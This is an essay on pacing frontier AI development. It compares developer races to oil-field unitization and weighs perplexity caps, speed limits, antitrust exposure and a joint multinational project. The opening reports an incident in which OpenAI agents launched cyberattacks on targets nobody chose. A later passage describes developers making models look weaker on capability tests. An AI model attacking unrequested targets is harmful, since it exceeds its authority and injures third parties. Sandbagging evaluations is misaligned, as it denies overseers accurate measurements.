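Chips and web pages have owners who can sell them, but nobody owns the time left for safety work before AI models become powerful enough to do great damage. The race among leading developers may use up that time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes this case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment (getting models to do what people intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He cites an incident this year in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

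### Time for safety work as the shared stock

Time to prepare for stronger AI models is more like the pressure in an oil pool than like the oil. Each well lowers the pressure for everyone, and no owner keeps what is lost. A developer that trains a stronger model gains customers but leaves everyone less time to prepare for the next one. Its rivals can't stop it, and holding back alone puts them at a disadvantage. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

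The comparison with pressure has limits. A gauge can measure the pressure in a pool, but nobody knows how many months remain before models become dangerous. The value of a month also depends on how good the models are. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Some progress therefore makes safety work more productive, whereas extracting oil never adds to a pool's pressure.

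Nobody owns a measurable share of the time either. An oil owner brings a tract to the unit, and engineers can estimate how much oil lies under it. AI developers could divide the right to advance by chips, revenue or the strength of their current models, but none of these measures how much of the time each developer is entitled to use up.

Much of the loss would also fall on people outside the industry. Suppose five equal developers could each release a stronger model a month early. Each early release would earn the developer $5 billion, including $2 billion from its rivals' customers. It would also cause $10 billion of expected harm, of which each of the five developers would bear $0.5 billion and the public the other $7.5 billion.

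| Who decides | Gain counted | Harm counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer | $5bn | $0.5bn | +$4.5bn, so it releases early |
| A unit of all five | $3bn | $2.5bn | +$0.5bn, so it releases early |
| Someone who also counts the public | $3bn | $10bn | −$7bn, so it waits |

The unit no longer gains by taking its own members' customers, but it still ignores three-quarters of the harm. Oil owners bear most of the harm from their race, so an operator acting for them has good reason to end it. A unit of AI developers would have less reason to end theirs, so the limit would have to come from someone accountable to the public.

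### The 2025 blueprint for a joint project

Proposals for slowing or reshaping the race would either pool resources in a joint project, which resembles a unit, or leave the developers separate and cap what each may build, which resembles prorationing.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in November 2025, is the fullest recent plan for a joint project. It proposes that "AI bridge powers" build leading models together. These are countries with good researchers, data and computing centres but too little of each to keep up alone. The United States and China would not be members. According to the blueprint, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent.

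The case for pooling is that training a model costs the same whether one country uses it or twenty, although running it costs more as more people use it. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost $20.6 billion. Members could contribute money, computing centres, data or staff. The blueprint follows the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, whose members pay in proportion to national income. Members might all receive the same rights to use the models, or rights in proportion to their contributions.

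Governments would oversee the project, and appointed managers would run it with enough freedom to avoid the slow consensus that has delayed other international projects, much as a committee oversees an oil unit and an operator runs it. The work would happen at a few core sites. The blueprint lets the founding members decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them to everyone.

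Smith and Libecap's rule for oil units, that cost shares should match revenue shares, would help the founders choose how to share costs. Suppose a new training run costs $3 billion and is worth $2.4 billion to the largest of three members, $1 billion to the second and $0.6 billion to the third. If each pays $1 billion, the largest gains $1.4 billion, the second breaks even and the third loses $0.4 billion, so the third votes against a run that would benefit the group by $1 billion. If they pay 60, 25 and 15 percent, matching their benefits, all three gain. But benefits from an AI model are much harder to estimate than barrels of oil, so members would probably base cost shares on national income instead.

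The project would not end the race. It is more like forced pooling than unitization. In forced pooling, small owners combine their tracts so that somebody can drill a well, which adds a well to the pool. A successful bridge-power project would likewise add a developer near the front. The blueprint argues that the project would compete for researchers by being more responsible and so push its rivals to improve. That may happen, but a project whose members want guaranteed access to leading models would also be under pressure to keep up with those rivals.

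The blueprint's figures may also be out of date. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000. If world capacity kept doubling every seven months, as it was doing in spring 2026, it has about quadrupled since October 2025. The blueprint counts on five European "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would be a large addition relative to the 79,000 but a much smaller one relative to the American total.

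### Thresholds and speed limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

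The post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the limit, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits".

Oil producers sometimes kept to a production cap without the state's help when a field had few firms. But the Oklahoma City field, which was as concentrated as a field with five equal-sized firms, later needed state quotas. AI has about five leading developers, so an agreement is plausible, but the oil record suggests that it would need an enforcer before long.

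Amodei's plan supplies part of the enforcement. Each developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as banks do with some of their supervisors, so that they could check whether the company was keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this on its own, and has since begun working with such evaluators. In November, Amodei (2026) asked in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that would require every developer to do the same. The legislation would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, set a speed limit to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and regulate the overall pace. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

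A threshold and a speed limit would affect rivals differently. Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on some agreed scale and its rival's scores 150. If both must stop at 165, the rival can catch up. If neither may gain more than 10 points a year, the leader can keep its 10-point lead. A speed limit therefore favors whoever is ahead when it starts. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked to slow it, and doubts that the industry should police itself.

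### The dispute over the yardstick

OpenAI suggested perplexity as the common measure. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word in a text. Its loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each word that actually came next, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one-eighth has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely words. If the probability is one-quarter, the loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity is better, so a cap on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

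Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most progress in AI comes from improving this one skill. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own perplexity scores, even though they show competitors where the company stands. Perplexity has tracked progress while many benchmarks became obsolete. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to a limit on compute because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

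On 4 December Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's own loss figures and an offer to collaborate. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. Loss measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, so it does not capture what the model gains in the next stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for success. Kaplan warned that a limit on loss would push developers to get more out of reinforcement learning.

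That gain can be large. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A floor set just below GPT-4o's perplexity would have allowed o3.

Oil regulators had the same problem in East Texas, where firms put pumps on wells that flowed without them to qualify for a guaranteed quota. A cap shifts effort to activities it does not cover. If an AI cap shifted effort to reinforcement learning, the result could be worse than waste, because reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems. Kaplan also pointed out that a capped developer could use the waiting time to find better training methods, then jump ahead when the limit loosened.

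A cap on perplexity would also give a company near the cap a reason to make its model look worse on tests rather than better, for instance by testing it on text that it handles badly. A common set of secret test texts, held by an outside body, would help with this, but not with reinforcement learning.

The two sides are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", and Kaplan wants shared measures too. But combining several measures would lead developers to argue, as oil owners do, over how much each should count. A developer that is strongest in reinforcement learning gives up least under a cap on loss, so it would want loss to count most.

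### What antitrust law allows

Competitors who agree to produce less run a serious risk of breaking antitrust law, and an oil unit can look like such an agreement. Texas antitrust law effectively barred units until 1949, when the legislature exempted voluntary agreements that the Railroad Commission approved.

Production limits are safer from antitrust challenge when a state orders them than when companies agree on them privately. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943) the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell. The Court assumed that the growers would have broken federal antitrust law by agreeing on the limits among themselves, but it upheld the programme because its force came from the legislature's command. Later cases also required the state to actively supervise such schemes. A compulsory oil unit fits these requirements well, because a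 regulator holds the hearing, makes the findings and issues the order.

No such order covers AI developers. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the chatbots' makers in a federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). They say that the companies agreed to slow down, largely on 12 September, when Amodei published the first essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all responded in support. They argue that slower progress makes a subscription worth less.

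The subscribers accept that each company may decide on its own to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they also don't object to companies asking the government for regulation. They object to rivals who "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". Public support for an essay is weak evidence of an agreement. If the companies had signed a pact to hold back their models, the subscribers' argument about harm would be much stronger, because a slowdown is meant to delay better products.

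Amodei had anticipated this difficulty, and his essay asked the government to mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them with a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver. Officials showed little sympathy for one. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), giving his personal opinion that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulations. In October, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks without an exemption.

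Antitrust specialists mostly think an exemption is unnecessary. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks developers already have several legal ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Guidance may come soon. According to the Chamber's *The Prompt* (2026), the Justice Department and the FTC are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, last issued in 2000.

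Guidance could settle whether developers may share test methods or warn each other about dangerous behaviour. It is much less likely to protect an agreement to withhold stronger models, which is what a cap requires. The oil procedure is better for such an agreement than a waiver, which lifts the antitrust ban and leaves the terms to the companies, much as the dissenters in *Palmer* feared. Congress could pass an oil-style law without creating a unit. Developers could then propose a limit, but a regulator would have to hear the objectors, find that the limit was necessary, and supervise it.

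### One operator over the leading models

The firm that runs an oil unit controls one pool and still has to compete with producers from other pools. A unit of all the leading AI developers would have no comparable rivals. It could raise prices, favour its own products and decide who gets access. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* adds that dependence on one company creates a single point of failure for national security, and that concentrated wealth and control over information could distort politics. OpenAI similarly argues in its post that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power".

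One answer is that AI is already concentrated. The antimonopoly article cites estimates that Nvidia designs 80 to 95 percent of the GPUs used for AI, and reports that three companies dominate the cloud market. It also argues that parts of AI tend towards natural monopoly, in which one large supplier is cheaper than several, and that antitrust cases are too slow to help. It recommends older tools, namely utility rules that require a dominant firm to serve everyone on fair terms, a public alternative offered by governments, and some suppliers owned by their users as cooperatives.

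These tools would control prices and access better than they would limit the operator's power. A utility commission can check an electricity bill, but the sole owner of the strongest model could use it in ways outsiders don't see, including to influence its regulator. Removing such an operator would also be harder than removing an oil operator with 40 percent of the votes. Splitting control among governments might reduce the danger. Abecassis and colleagues argue that if members had different interests, it would be harder for them to keep the technology from everyone else. That is a fair argument for having several owners, but shared ownership does not replace the check that a rival provides.

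A single operator would also end competition over safety. Amodei says Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. A single operator would not face this pressure because it would have no rivals to lose recruits to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that leads in order to set an example also draws its rivals into racing faster. Caps would limit the racing while preserving competition, so they suit the danger Amodei describes better than a joint operator would.

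### Developers beyond the order's reach

Caps and units both fail if important developers stay outside. The owners in the Slaughter field could protect their partial units with wells along the boundaries. AI developers have no similar protection, so a limit on American developers can't gain more time than their lead. If Chinese developers are six months behind and don't slow down, a halt in the United States gains about six months, much less than the year or two that Amodei wants.

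Amodei wants democratic countries to coordinate first, then seek an agreement with China while keeping export controls on chips. He considers a halt infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz defends this plan against the objection that China would pull ahead, arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Export controls would then act somewhat like a barrier around an oil pool, but an imperfect one, because developers can get more from the chips they already have.

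An agreement with China would need checks on both sides. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. It would help after an accident, but it can't show whether anyone has exceeded a limit. Amodei's embedded evaluators could show that, but each government would have to let outsiders into the companies it considers most important to its security.
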